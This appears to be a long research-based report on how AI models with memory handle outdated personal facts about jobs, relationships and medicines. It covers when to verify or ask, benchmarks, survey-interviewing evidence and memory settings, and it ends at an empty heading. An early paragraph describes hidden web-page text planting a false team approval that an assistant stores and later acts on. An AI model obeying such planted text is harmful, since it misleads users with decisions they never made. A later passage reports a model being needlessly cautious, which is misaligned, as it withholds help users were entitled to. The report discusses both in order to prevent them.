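Whether to check a source or ask the user depends on who has authority over the fact, a distinction made in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, August 2026). A restaurant's website can settle whether the restaurant is open next month, and asking the user would only make them look it up. Only the user can settle their own intentions, such as what they mean by "make it like last time" when several earlier documents fit. The same is usually true of their personal circumstances, since few outside records would show that Ines and Sam have separated.

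A source may also be valid for one statement and not another. In an example from *SAFE-Mem* (2026), Alice wants a summary of a web page that compares password managers. Hidden text on the page claims that her team has already approved a product called LockNest, and the assistant stores this as a fact about Alice. Three weeks later, it recommends LockNest because of an approval she never gave. The page was a valid source for the review's contents but not for her team's decisions.

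Some personal circumstances depend on documents. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) describes Leah, a divorced parent whose co-parenting app contains a flexible plan she doesn't remember agreeing to. A saved plan initialed by both parents sets fixed alternating weeks. Asking Leah which plan applies would not resolve the dispute, because her ex-husband relies on the other one. The assistant should compare where the two plans came from and suggest written confirmation or professional advice.

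Documents about Ines would settle only some questions. A recent payslip would show that she was still employed at the hospital last month. A prescription would show what her doctor prescribed, but not whether she takes it. Neither would show whether she wants to go on holiday with Sam.

When the answer may be in the user's own records, the assistant can search before asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice with separate costs for each search, for interrupting the user, for the user's time in answering and for every period the task remains unfinished. Let *r* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

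*rα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *α*)ᵏ)

With *r* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.7, the first search has a 42% chance of finding the answer. If it fails, the second has a 22% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the assistant should soon stop searching and ask the user.

When there is other work to do, it may be better to ask early. While drafting Ines's loan application, an assistant could ask about her employer, then complete the other sections and keep looking for a payslip. If it found one before she replied, it could withdraw the question. In the model, every successful search returns the right answer. That is optimistic for personal records, since a payslip from 2025 is easy to find and may be out of date.

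Searching outside the user's records can also harm their privacy. Li, Yao and Zheng warn that a search can reveal sensitive information to whoever runs the service. An assistant that searched social media to find out whether Sam had moved out would probably upset Ines far more than one that asked her.

### How well models choose between checking and asking

*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* is also a benchmark. Each item gives a model an earlier remark, a possible memory based on it and a later situation in which the memory might be useful. The model chooses one of four actions:

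- *persist*, which stores the memory as a lasting fact or preference
- *ephemeral*, which limits it to its original context, such as one report
- *verify*, which checks an outside source
- *clarify*, which asks the user

The main test has 70 items. Two people who were not authors labelled them independently and agreed on 94%, and a third person settled the disagreements. The researchers gave each model the definitions, either alone or with a written policy of five rules. In another version, the model had to call one of four software tools, such as one that writes to memory or one that asks the user.

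| Model | Correct with definitions only | Correct with written policy | Correct when choosing tools | Needed checks chosen, with policy | Needed questions chosen, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 85.7% | 51.4% | 17 of 18 | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 84.3% | 52.9% | 18 of 18 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.7% | 62.9% | 34.3% | 17 of 18 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 62.9% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

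The written policy helped Haiku a lot. The other three models gained less, and their gains could be due to chance. The policy lacked several rules that the human labellers had followed. One was to ask the user when it is unclear whether an old preference still applies and a mistake would matter, which is similar to the decision about Ines's job. The researchers have written a complete policy but have not tested it.

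When the models named an action instead of calling a tool, all four recognised the need to check more often than the need to ask, whether they were given the definitions alone, the written policy or four worked examples. Li, Yao and Zheng warn against concluding that models generally prefer checking. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the twelve differences were statistically significant, and none of those involved a Claude model. They added these tests after reviewers commented on the paper, and they treat them as exploratory. Only 12 items called for a question, so one different answer changes the share by 8 points, and those items may have been harder.

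The benchmark's answers are also fairly predictable. A model that always chose the most common correct action in each of the seven scenario categories would score 80%. A high score may therefore show only that a model recognises the type of scenario, not that it weighs the particular fact.

Accuracy fell when the models chose tools, although Haiku's drop could be due to chance. Gemma called the memory-writing tool on 41 of the 70 items and never asked the user. But the tool version also had different wording and left out the written policy, so the tools may not have caused the drop. A developer should still test an assistant with its real tools, because each model made the same choice in both versions on at most 57% of items.

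The benchmark's labels assume that storing a wrong memory does more harm than asking an unnecessary question. When storing a memory and a more cautious action seemed equally good, the labellers followed a rule to choose the cautious one. The reason given is that a wrong memory can affect many later answers, while the user can see an unnecessary question. The researchers did not measure either harm. For a user who finds questions very annoying, some of the answers the benchmark marks as correct would be wrong.

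Newer models also rarely ask when users leave out something important. On *PersonaCUABench*'s information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs. These October 2026 figures concern missing instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about old personal facts.

### The case for asking rarely

Many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* analysed 609 questions from all its models. Of these, 53% were about something the user had already stated, 23% had nothing to do with what the user needed, and only 24% addressed a real omission. An assistant that first reread the request and its memory could cut most of its questions without losing useful information.

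An assistant can also get better results while asking fewer questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on simulated household tasks in which users had preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It also did better than a system that always asked.

A general instruction not to disturb the user is less effective. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was either a supervisor or a very busy executive. With the executive, each question improved the results more, but the agent completed only 56% of the task's checkpoints, compared with 64.9% with the supervisor. It evidently did not ask some necessary questions.

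Users also differ in how much they mind being asked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Bother Me Again?* that repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations can make an assistant tiresome even when it completes every task, so it should remember how each user wants to be asked. They tested this with four simulated users whose personalities came from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Over 99 sessions, each user reacted to the assistant's behaviour without stating the preference behind the reaction. The assistant then had to choose the right behaviour in new situations.

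Without any memory, four models from 2026 chose correctly 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for random choices. The average rose to 59.2% when the assistant kept notes in a file and read the whole file each time. Three systems that searched a larger memory stayed at about 50%. In one case, all three had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but their searches returned the subject of earlier conversations instead. A preference such as "don't ask about my family" should therefore be in every prompt, because a search for holiday plans may not find it.

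The models had the most trouble following preferences about how to request information and handle several topics, with 34% to 44% correct. Even when told the right setting, they often asked too little and acted on assumptions if the user wanted step-by-step questions. The study therefore supports adapting to the user more than asking as little as possible. Its users were simulated, so it doesn't show how much real people mind being asked.

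The assistant could also apply a preference to the wrong part of a user's life. With the notes file, it applied a work preference at home, or the reverse, in 27% of the cases where the two differed. This could be dangerous if Ines asked for fewer questions about recipes and the assistant stopped asking about her medicines. A general preference for fewer questions should raise *A*, but not rule out questions altogether. If *A* were 10 instead of 1, the assistant would use her remembered job in the sleep plan without asking, but the expected loss of 480 in the interaction check would still justify a question.

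Users may not mind a useful question much. In the study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the answer. They rated the answer's usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 without questions, a difference that could be due to chance. But study participants expect to spend time on the task, so these results are weak evidence of how users would react to their twentieth question in a month.

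One answer can also be useful many times. Suppose Ines's job will affect ten replies over the next few months, and relying on the old entry has an expected harm of 0.3 per reply, on a scale where the harm of asking her is 1. No single reply justifies asking, but the ten together do, because their expected harm is 3. The assistant should ask once, save the answer with a new observation date and not ask again until there is a good reason to doubt it.

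### The case for leaving a fact out

The basic rule compares asking with silent use, but sometimes the assistant should do neither and leave the fact out. Let *B* be the benefit of mentioning or using a fact if it is true, compared with an answer that leaves it out, so that leaving it out is worth zero. Silent use is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*W*. Asking is worth *pB* − *A*, if the assistant gives the general response when the user says the fact is wrong.

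Suppose Ines asks for ideas for a week by the sea, and *p* is 0.93 for her relationship with Sam. Opening with "you and Sam" might have a benefit of 0.5 if they are together and a harm of 20 if they have separated. Silent use is worth 0.465 − 1.4 = −0.94, and asking is worth 0.465 − 1 = −0.54. Leaving Sam out is therefore best, even though they are very probably still together. If she later asks the assistant to book the trip, it will need to know who is travelling, so *B* will be much larger and asking will be worthwhile.

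A fact that is irrelevant to the request has no such benefit, even if it is true. Pulipaka and colleagues found in their benchmark that stored facts distorted answers about unrelated areas of life. They also tested whether stored beliefs would bias answers to questions that called for an objective response. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%. A case counted as a failure if any of three attempts was biased, and the cases were chosen for their difficulty, so bias should be less common in ordinary conversations.

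Assistants can also leave out facts that would have helped. In the same benchmark, irrelevant facts distorted GPT-5.2's answers in only 4% of cases, but it failed to make full use of helpful facts in 23%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 18% and 2%. The researchers then filtered memories by how closely their wording matched the question. The strictest filter reduced distortion from 50% to zero but raised failures to use helpful facts from 20% to 97%. When another model selected the memories, distortion fell to 31% and failures to use helpful facts rose from 19% to 27%.

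Similar wording is evidently a poor test of whether a fact matters. A question about a painkiller may share no words with "User takes sertraline", while a question about a book set in a hospital closely resembles Ines's job entry. The assistant has to consider whether the fact would improve the answer, which a model can do better than a filter that compares wording.

Even a current and relevant preference can do harm if the assistant applies it too broadly. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave assistants a stored preference for short answers and then asked for help with 20 personal choices. Depending on the model, 3% to 38% of the answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off, compared with at most 3% when the memory was neutral. The user had asked for brevity and would not know that the stored preference had caused the assistant to leave out the trade-off.

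Models may include a remembered fact in a response even when they can correctly classify it as inappropriate. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models whether a stored preference was appropriate for a particular recipient or task. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the inappropriate preferences in one dataset. But when it wrote the response itself, the same preferences appeared so strongly that an automatic judge scored the leakage 9.44 out of 10.

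The researchers measured the decision with a score

*s* = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

which is above zero when the model favours applying the preference. They compared a prompt that asked only for this decision with one that also asked for an answer afterwards. The request for an answer raised the score for appropriate and inappropriate preferences alike, before the model had written any of the answer. The model could still rank appropriate preferences above inappropriate ones about as well as before, but more of the inappropriate ones now scored above zero.

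This suggests a simple correction: subtracting the average shift from each score. On one dataset, this raised the share of inappropriate preferences that Ministral-3-8B rejected from 15% to 71%. The researchers also had models decide which preferences to use in a separate call, then gave them that decision when they wrote the answer. On the same dataset, leakage fell from 9.0–9.5 to 1.1–3.3 across four models, and appropriate preferences still appeared in the answers.

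The separate call helped much less when the model had to infer the preferences from past conversations. Leakage fell from a range of 6.2 to 7.3 to a range of 4.9 to 6.2. The models tested were open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and the preferences were unsuitable for the situation, not out of date. But STALE reports a similar pattern for outdated facts, which models often recognise when asked directly but still use in a plan. An assistant is therefore likely to do better if it decides what to do with each important fact before writing the answer.

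## How to ask about jobs, relationships and health

When an assistant asks about a stored fact, its wording affects how accurate the answer is and how the user feels about the question. Researchers have compared wordings for decades in panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly over months or years. An interviewer can ask a fresh question, such as "What is your job?", or read back the person's earlier answer, as in "Last time you said you were a nurse. Is that still the case?" Reading back is the main form of *dependent interviewing*, the use of earlier answers in a later interview.

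### Reading back an old answer or asking afresh

Asking a question again without mentioning the earlier answer makes people appear to change more than they do. Sala and Lynn (2004), in *Measuring Change in Employment Characteristics*, interviewed people in the UK twice, about 17 months apart, and randomly assigned each person a version of the second interview. Of those in work both times, 52.8% appeared to have changed occupation when the interviewer asked afresh, compared with 23.5% when the interviewer read back the earlier answer.

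Many of the extra changes were not real. Among people who had stayed in the same job and answered afresh, 37.1% received a different occupation code because someone had described the same work in different words. The figure was zero when the interviewer read back the earlier answer, but only because anyone who confirmed that answer kept the old code. Management duties give a fairer comparison. Among people who had stayed in the same job, 16.1% appeared to have gained or lost them when asked afresh, compared with 2.2% when the interviewer read back the earlier answer.

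The official American labour survey used to ask about occupation afresh every month, and it overstated how often people changed jobs. Since 1994 its interviewers have instead asked most people to verify their earlier answer, according to Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*. An assistant that asks Ines what she does for a living could also mistake a new description of her job for a new job. If she answers "I'm on a surgical ward", it has to work out whether this is the hospital job it already knows about.

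Web surveys are closer to a written chat. In *Testing the Measurement Error of Dependent Interviewing in a Self-Administered Mode*, Engstrom and Sinibaldi (2023) asked 2,574 people with doctorates about their jobs. Coders then judged which changes in the written answers were meaningful, so adding "Ann Arbor" to "University of Michigan" did not count. When people answered without seeing their earlier answers, 48.3% of the changes were meaningful, compared with 87% to 89% when they saw them.

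But seeing an old answer may also have hidden some real changes. The percentages imply about 630 meaningful changes among the 878 people who answered afresh, and only about 350 and 400 in the two slightly smaller groups that saw their old answers. Some of the difference may come from people describing the same job in very different words, but some respondents admitted leaving an answer they knew was no longer true.

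### When people confirm something false

People often accept a false reminder, as a data error in a German survey showed. Interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving unemployment benefit at the time of the last interview, although the households had said then that the payments had ended. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, compared the answers with official records. The reminder was false for 280 of the households whose records they could check, and 64.3% of those did not correct it. People who accepted it were also more likely to misreport whether they currently received the benefit (12%, compared with 1% of those who objected).

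The wording of the question probably contributed to the errors. Interviewers asked until when the household had received the benefit, so people had to contradict the question to correct the mistake. Complicated histories also made errors more likely. If the payments had ended one to three months before the previous interview, 80% accepted the reminder, compared with 48% if they had ended at least 14 months before. Eggs and Jäckle found no clear link between errors and signs of boredom or carelessness.

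Ines knows where she works much better than most people remember the dates of old benefit payments, so she would be more likely to correct an error about her job. Even so, an assistant checking whether she still works at the hospital shouldn't ask how long her commute there takes. If she has left and doesn't correct the assumption, the assistant may treat her reply as confirmation that she still works there.

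*Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016) tested different questions for ending a reminder of an earlier answer, in two British experiments and one German one. In Britain, "Has that changed?" led more people to report a change than "Is that still the case?", but some of them then gave the same answer as before. In Germany, "Has that changed?" led to slightly fewer reports of change. The study found no evidence that people said yes to whatever the interviewer asked.

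They recommend asking "Is that still the case?", which is a sensible default but has only a small advantage. In 85.4% of cases, the German answers matched official records on whether there had been a change, with no significant difference between wordings. Asking afresh, without reading back the earlier answer, did about as well overall. Reading it back helped mainly when the person's situation had stayed the same.

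An interviewer can also ask the question without mentioning the old answer, then use the old answer to check the new one. In Sala and Lynn's experiment, this reduced false changes less than reading the old answer back first. But Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures*, studied reports of income in the Netherlands and found some risk to accuracy from reading back first and none from checking afterwards. Asking first and checking afterwards therefore makes sense when wrongly confirming an old answer would be dangerous, as with medicines.

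People in surveys seem to like it when interviewers remember their answers. For *Exploring Confidentiality Issues Related to Dependent Interviewing*, Pascale and Mayer asked 23 Americans how they felt about it after a second interview, and none was surprised or concerned. One said, "I didn't expect you to throw it away." But this was a small group of paid volunteers discussing work, income and health insurance, and the researchers caution that more sensitive subjects might produce different reactions. The participants also knew the interviewer had come to update their answers, whereas someone asking an assistant for a recipe does not expect questions about their life.

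### What users of AI companions object to

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of companions and other virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One of the eight complained that a companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. The companion also asked "are you okay?" while the same person was happily singing karaoke, because they had been in a low mood two days before. Another of the eight wanted an iced drink on a hot day, and the companion reminded them not to have anything cold.

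Only the cold was clearly out of date. The low mood was real and recent but had nothing to do with the karaoke. The user who wanted an iced drink may still have preferred to avoid cold drinks in general and made an exception that day. An assistant could therefore estimate every fact's age correctly and still annoy people by mentioning facts at the wrong moment.

The participants also liked some reminders and disliked having to repeat themselves. One was pleased when a companion asked whether the jasmine from an earlier chat had dried, because the question continued something they had been doing together. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and most participants used companions for role-play or daily company. People who use an assistant mainly for letters and travel plans may want fewer personal questions.

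### The Reconsider procedure

The interviews led to Reconsider, a set of written instructions for five checks that a model makes before it uses a memory. The table shows how the checks apply to the low mood and the karaoke.

| Check | What the model considers | The low mood during karaoke |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, how old is it, and does it still hold? | It was the user's own mood, but it may have passed |
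| Boundary and permission | Does the user allow this use? | The user has not closed the subject |
| Marginal value | Would the reply be worse without it? | No |
| Present justification | Is there a reason to use it now? | No, the user is enjoying the evening |
| Scope | Does the memory support the conclusion? | One low mood does not show that the user is fragile |

Doing well on one check doesn't make up for failing another. After the checks, the model can ignore the memory, let it shape the reply without mentioning it, mention it where needed, or ask permission to use it. In the karaoke case, it should ignore the low mood. If the model asks permission, the question should be easy to decline and should not reveal what the memory contains.

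In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported a test of the procedure on 80 invented situations and five models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model wrote one reply using Reconsider and another using a few brief rules. Two other models compared the 400 pairs without knowing which reply was which. GPT-6 Pro preferred the Reconsider reply in 146 pairs and the other in 85, a net advantage of 15 percentage points, and called the rest ties. Claude Fable 5.1 preferred the Reconsider reply in 203 pairs and the other in 112, a net advantage of 23 points.

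These results don't show that users prefer Reconsider, because no users rated the replies. When both judges chose a winner, they agreed only 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each judge was also relatively favorable to models from its own maker. Both judges found a clear benefit only for DeepSeek and Gemini. For Claude, the benefit could be due to chance, and for GPT, the judges disagreed about which version was better.

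Most of the advantage may also come from the general conversation advice in Reconsider's long instructions. A further test with DeepSeek and Claude compared the full instructions with a version that left out only the parts about memory. The full version was ahead by 6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other. In the main test, the same two models had gained about 22 and 20 points over the brief rules.

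Individual replies are more useful than the totals for deciding how to word a question. In one situation, a user who had worried about an exam for two weeks wanted to celebrate after it went well. The ordinary reply suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which reminded the user of both. With Reconsider, DeepSeek congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. Both judges preferred this reply.

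In another situation, Reconsider made the model too cautious. A user who had mentioned a delayed project and a lease renewal said that "that thing" was ruining their sleep. Following Reconsider, Grok replied that it couldn't guess what the user meant. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply, which named the two likely causes and asked which one the user meant. If an assistant already knows the likely answers and the subject is open, the user can choose between them more easily than explain everything again.

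### Asking about a job

Suppose Ines asks whether to learn Italian online or in a class on Tuesday evenings. The latest information about her work, from June 2025, is still that she has a hospital job, and the best choice depends on whether she works shifts.

| Possible reply | Problem or advantage |
|---|---|
| "With your hospital shifts, the online course is better." | She may no longer work shifts |
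| "What do you do for work these days?" | She has to repeat herself, and her answer may not mention her hours |
| "How are things at the hospital?" | The question assumes that she still works there, and she has to wait for advice |
| "If you still work shifts, as you did in June 2025, choose the online course. If your Tuesday evenings are free, choose the class, because you'll get more practice speaking." | She gets useful advice whether or not her job has changed |

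If one option were better in nearly every case, the assistant could replace the conditional answer with a short aside that includes the date, such as "I've assumed you still work shifts, as you mentioned in June 2025." The date lets Ines see why the assumption may be wrong, so a mistake looks less like carelessness.

To help a user with a loan application, the assistant needs to know for certain who employs her now. It could ask, "In June 2025 you said you worked as a nurse at the hospital. Is that still the case? If not, who is your employer now?" The last question saves another exchange if she has changed jobs. She also doesn't have to explain why she left, which she may prefer not to discuss if the hospital dismissed her.

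The word "still" can be ambiguous. One person Pascale and Mayer interviewed had lost her job and later returned to the same employer in a different position, so she found it hard to say whether she "still" worked there. Ines might have the same difficulty if she had moved to another ward or reduced her hours. The assistant should therefore ask about the detail the task requires, such as her employer's name for a lender or her hours for a timetable of Italian lessons.

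### Asking about a relationship

The assistant last heard about Sam in June 2025. Since then, the user and Sam may have stayed together, separated or married, or Sam may have died. At typical rates of separation they are probably still together, but the assistant should word its question to be acceptable in any of these situations.

If Ines asks the assistant to book a week by the sea, it can ask, "How many people are travelling, and how many beds do you need?" It needs the answer to book the rooms, and because the question doesn't mention Sam, she can answer without explaining anything. If she replies "two adults", the assistant shouldn't record that she and Sam are still together, because she may be going with her sister.

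Some other wordings would be worse:

- "Will Sam want a sea view too?" This assumes that the relationship continues.
- "Are you and Sam still together?" This would be odd if they are happy and painful if they are not, and the booking doesn't require an answer.
- "Since you may be travelling alone now, here are some hotels for single guests." This assumes that the relationship has ended because she hasn't mentioned Sam lately.

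In surveys, "Is that still the case?" works well for jobs, but none of the experiments described here tested it on relationships. Someone whose partner has died could find "Is Sam still your partner?" hard to answer even with a yes or a no, because many bereaved people still call the person who died their husband, wife or partner.

Sometimes the task depends on the relationship. If Ines wants to know whether she qualifies for a benefit that depends on who lives in her home, the assistant can ask, "Does anyone else live with you at the moment?" For an emergency contact, it can ask whom she would like to name. These questions would be on the forms anyway, so they don't suggest that the assistant has been wondering about her private life.

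If she answers that Sam died in the spring, a good reply would be, "I'm so sorry about Sam. I'll leave the emergency contact blank for now, and you can add someone whenever you're ready." The assistant should record Sam's death and the date she mentioned it, and stop including Sam in plans. It shouldn't describe Sam as a former partner. It should keep what she has said about their life together, because she may later want help with a eulogy or a photo album. It shouldn't bring up the death when she next asks for a recipe.

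### Asking about health and medicines

An assistant rarely needs to ask about an acute illness such as a cold. It can take the cold into account when the user asks about going for a run the next day. A month later, it should stop using the entry without asking whether the cold is gone. A user who is still coughing and wants help will probably say so.

If a user has a chronic condition such as type 1 diabetes, the assistant may need to ask about their current treatment. Asking whether they still have diabetes would show that it doesn't understand the disease.

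An assistant can't reliably infer a user's condition from the medicine they take. Doctors prescribe sertraline, for example, for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder as well as depression. If a user has mentioned only that they take sertraline, the assistant shouldn't write "because of your depression".

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists use *medication reconciliation* to check medicine lists that may be out of date. They compare the list in the patient's record with what the patient actually takes. Hospitals do this when they admit and discharge patients, and many clinics do it at every visit, even if the list is recent. They often find that a patient has stopped taking a listed medicine, takes a different dose or has started something unlisted, such as a medicine or supplement bought without a prescription.

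This experience shows why asking "Do you still take sertraline?" is not enough. Suppose Ines has a sore knee and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen raises the risk of stomach bleeding when taken with sertraline, but also when taken with a blood thinner, which she may have started since June 2025. If the assistant asked only about sertraline, she could truthfully say she had stopped and not mention the blood thinner.

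People can also forget things when they have to list them from memory. *The effects of dependent interviewing on responses to questions on income sources* reports that people asked afresh could leave out significantly more sources of income than people whom interviewers reminded of earlier answers, especially sources that were easy to forget. The same may be true of a medicine that someone takes only when needed. The assistant could combine the two methods:

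"Which medicines do you take now, including any you buy without a prescription? You mentioned sertraline in June 2025. If you still take it, I suggest checking with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, because taking both raises the risk of stomach bleeding."

The first question lets her mention new medicines, and the reminder makes her less likely to forget sertraline. She also gets the most important warning without having to reply. If someone else might see the screen or hear the answer, for example on a smart speaker the family shares, the assistant should ask the open question first and mention sertraline only if necessary. If her answer leaves out sertraline, the assistant should find out whether she has stopped taking it. If she says she takes Lustral, the assistant should recognise this as a brand of sertraline and not record a change.

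### When to ask and when to stop

An assistant should ask about a personal fact when the current task depends on it and the answer is worth the interruption under the expected-cost rule. The user can then usually see why the assistant is asking. Ines can see why a loan application requires her employer's name, but she would wonder why the assistant asked about her job while suggesting a soup. A yearly review of everything the assistant remembers would force her to think about Sam and her medicine on a day when she only wanted a recipe.

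The assistant should normally ask once. If Ines ignores a question about her hours, it can give general advice without treating her silence as confirmation. It should ask again only if she says something that casts doubt on the old fact, a long time has passed, or a later task carries a much greater risk. Medicines are a partial exception, because a list can change at any time and a mistake can be dangerous. If she has confirmed her list recently, though, the assistant need only ask a short question, such as "Have you started or stopped any medicines since 5 December?"

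When the assistant saves her answer with its date, it should stay close to her words. If she says "I'm not at the hospital any more", the entry should not say that she has stopped nursing. The German benefit survey also shows that counting a failure to object as confirmation is risky, particularly when the question assumed the fact.

When a user has closed a subject, the assistant should not reopen it. One of the companion users kept trying to move on from a painful experience, but the companion kept returning to it. Another started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of an unrelated task. People may therefore close a subject without saying "don't mention this again". If they raise it again, the assistant should help as usual.

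Guo and colleagues argue that a closed subject also rules out hints and silent use of the information. Following that rule could be dangerous if Ines had told the assistant never to bring up her sertraline and then asked about ibuprofen. The assistant can avoid the conflict by asking everyone who wants advice on a painkiller which other medicines they take, as a pharmacist would. Ines would then get the same question whether or not the assistant knew about her sertraline, and she could decide whether to mention it.

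## What users can inspect and correct, and what the law requires

Ines can correct an old fact without waiting for her assistant to ask about it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have settings where users can read what the assistant remembers and change it. The table shows the main controls for personal accounts in early December 2026, though some depend on the user's plan, country or app.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
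|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version | Short files by topic | A summary sorted into categories such as work and relationships |
| How to correct a fact | Edit the summary, or mention the correction in a chat | Edit the file, or mention the correction in a chat | Edit the summary, or type an instruction to change it |
| Clues to a fact's age | The chat it came from, if ChatGPT lists it as a source | The old chat, if Claude finds it in a search and cites it | A history of changes to the memory |
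| Where else the fact may remain | Old chats, files and connected apps | Old chats | Old chats and connected apps |

### What the summaries leave out

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. Ines could therefore find no mention of Sam in the summary and still get a holiday plan for two. Some answers have a "Sources" list below them, which may also be incomplete, showing chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed. She can open an old chat from the list to see what she said.

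Google began rolling out Gemini's memory summary in November 2026. It is officially for adults in the US with a paid plan, but it also worked on a free account elsewhere, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026). Users without the summary can ask Gemini what it remembers, but *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) found the answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

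Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page describes a date beside each fact showing when the user last confirmed it. Gemini's history of changes can't replace such a date, because the system may reword an entry long after the user last mentioned the subject. Users can write the date into the entry themselves, as in "Worked at the hospital as of June 2025".

### Correcting, hiding and deleting

If Sam has moved out, Ines can correct ChatGPT's memory by writing "Sam and I separated in October 2026." She can also select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to Sam but leaves the original chat in place and doesn't record that the relationship has ended.

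Deleting the fact takes more work. OpenAI tells users to remove it from the summary, the saved memories, every chat and file that contains it, and any connected app. Deleting either a saved memory or the chat it came from can leave the other in place. If Ines misses a copy, ChatGPT may use it again, with no record that the fact is out of date. Correcting an outdated fact is therefore usually safer than deleting it, unless she doesn't want the assistant to keep the information at all.

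Claude and Gemini can both retain a fact after a user deletes it in one place. When a user deletes a chat, Claude keeps the memory entries it made from that chat, according to Anthropic. When a user deletes an entry, the chat remains, and on paid plans Claude can still find it unless the user turns off a separate search setting. Google tells Gemini users to delete every chat containing the fact and disconnect the app it came from, since Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place. Deleting an email may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

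Ellis told Gemini to forget that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. That trace is harmless, but a similar one left by a deleted record of a medicine could reveal what the user wanted to remove.

Claude has a setting, off by default, that lets it save information on sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics. When the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves such information, so the user can check the entry right away. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has already saved, so Ines can't use it to keep her sertraline entry while blocking new health details. Claude never saves some information, such as immigration status, even on request. That information can't become outdated in Claude's memory, but the user has to explain it each time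 it matters.

Private chats can also leave memory out of date. ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories but never update them, and Claude's incognito chats add nothing to memory. If Ines discusses her separation only in a temporary chat, ChatGPT will still remember that she lives with Sam. People are likely to use private chats for painful subjects they seldom mention elsewhere, so a user's silence about such a subject in ordinary chats is even weaker evidence that the remembered facts are still true.

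Some systems delete information after a fixed time. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Gemini deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, but keeps instructions users asked it to save until the user deletes them. In some organisations, Claude deletes memory entries that it hasn't updated within the organisation's retention period. These limits remove old information whether or not it is still true, so an assistant can lose a note about a user's permanent disability along with one about an old marathon plan.

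### A forgotten rule with no visible error

Users are unlikely to correct a memory if they can't see its effect. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026), a researcher describes telling an AI tool in 2025 to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and white papers. For months, the tool filtered these out because of one line in its memory file.

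The tool never reported an error because it was following the instruction correctly. Colleagues kept emailing papers that the tool should have found, and Illingworth eventually read the file and noticed the rule. Illingworth adds that asking the tool to list its rules would not have revealed this one.

The entry still accurately recorded what Illingworth had asked for, but the reason for the rule had weakened as the field changed. An assistant that checked only whether facts about the user were still true would have missed this.

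When an assistant leaves out results because of a remembered preference, it should tell the user with a note such as "I left out 14 preprints because in 2025 you asked for only peer-reviewed work." Users can't correct an outdated preference if they don't notice that it is being applied.

### Moving memories to another assistant

Users who switch assistants can take the remembered facts about them along. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which then lists what it remembers. Each entry is supposed to follow the form "[date saved, if available] - memory content" and keep the user's own words where possible. The user pastes the list into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as new entries.

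The date a fact was observed can get lost at several points. The old assistant may never have stored it, or may instead give the date when it last rewrote its summary. The model writing the list may leave out the date or invent one. The new assistant may then save an undated fact with only the date of the import.

Suppose Ines moves her sertraline entry, which dates from June 2025, to a new assistant in December 2026. At the 35% yearly rate of stopping or switching assumed earlier, the chance that she still takes it is 0.52 on the day of the import and 0.42 six months later. If the new assistant treats the entry as if it were recorded on the day of the import, it will estimate these chances as 1 and 0.81.

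If the new assistant sorts facts by when it received them, an undated entry about the hospital could also replace what Ines has already told it about the school. The assistant should store the import date separately, treat the age of undated facts as unknown, and never let them replace a dated fact automatically.

Gemini can import a similar list or a full chat history, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. A full history is better for judging a fact's age if the export includes message dates. But it also brings back every old remark, including facts the user corrected only in the old assistant's memory settings.

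### The duty of accuracy and the right to rectification

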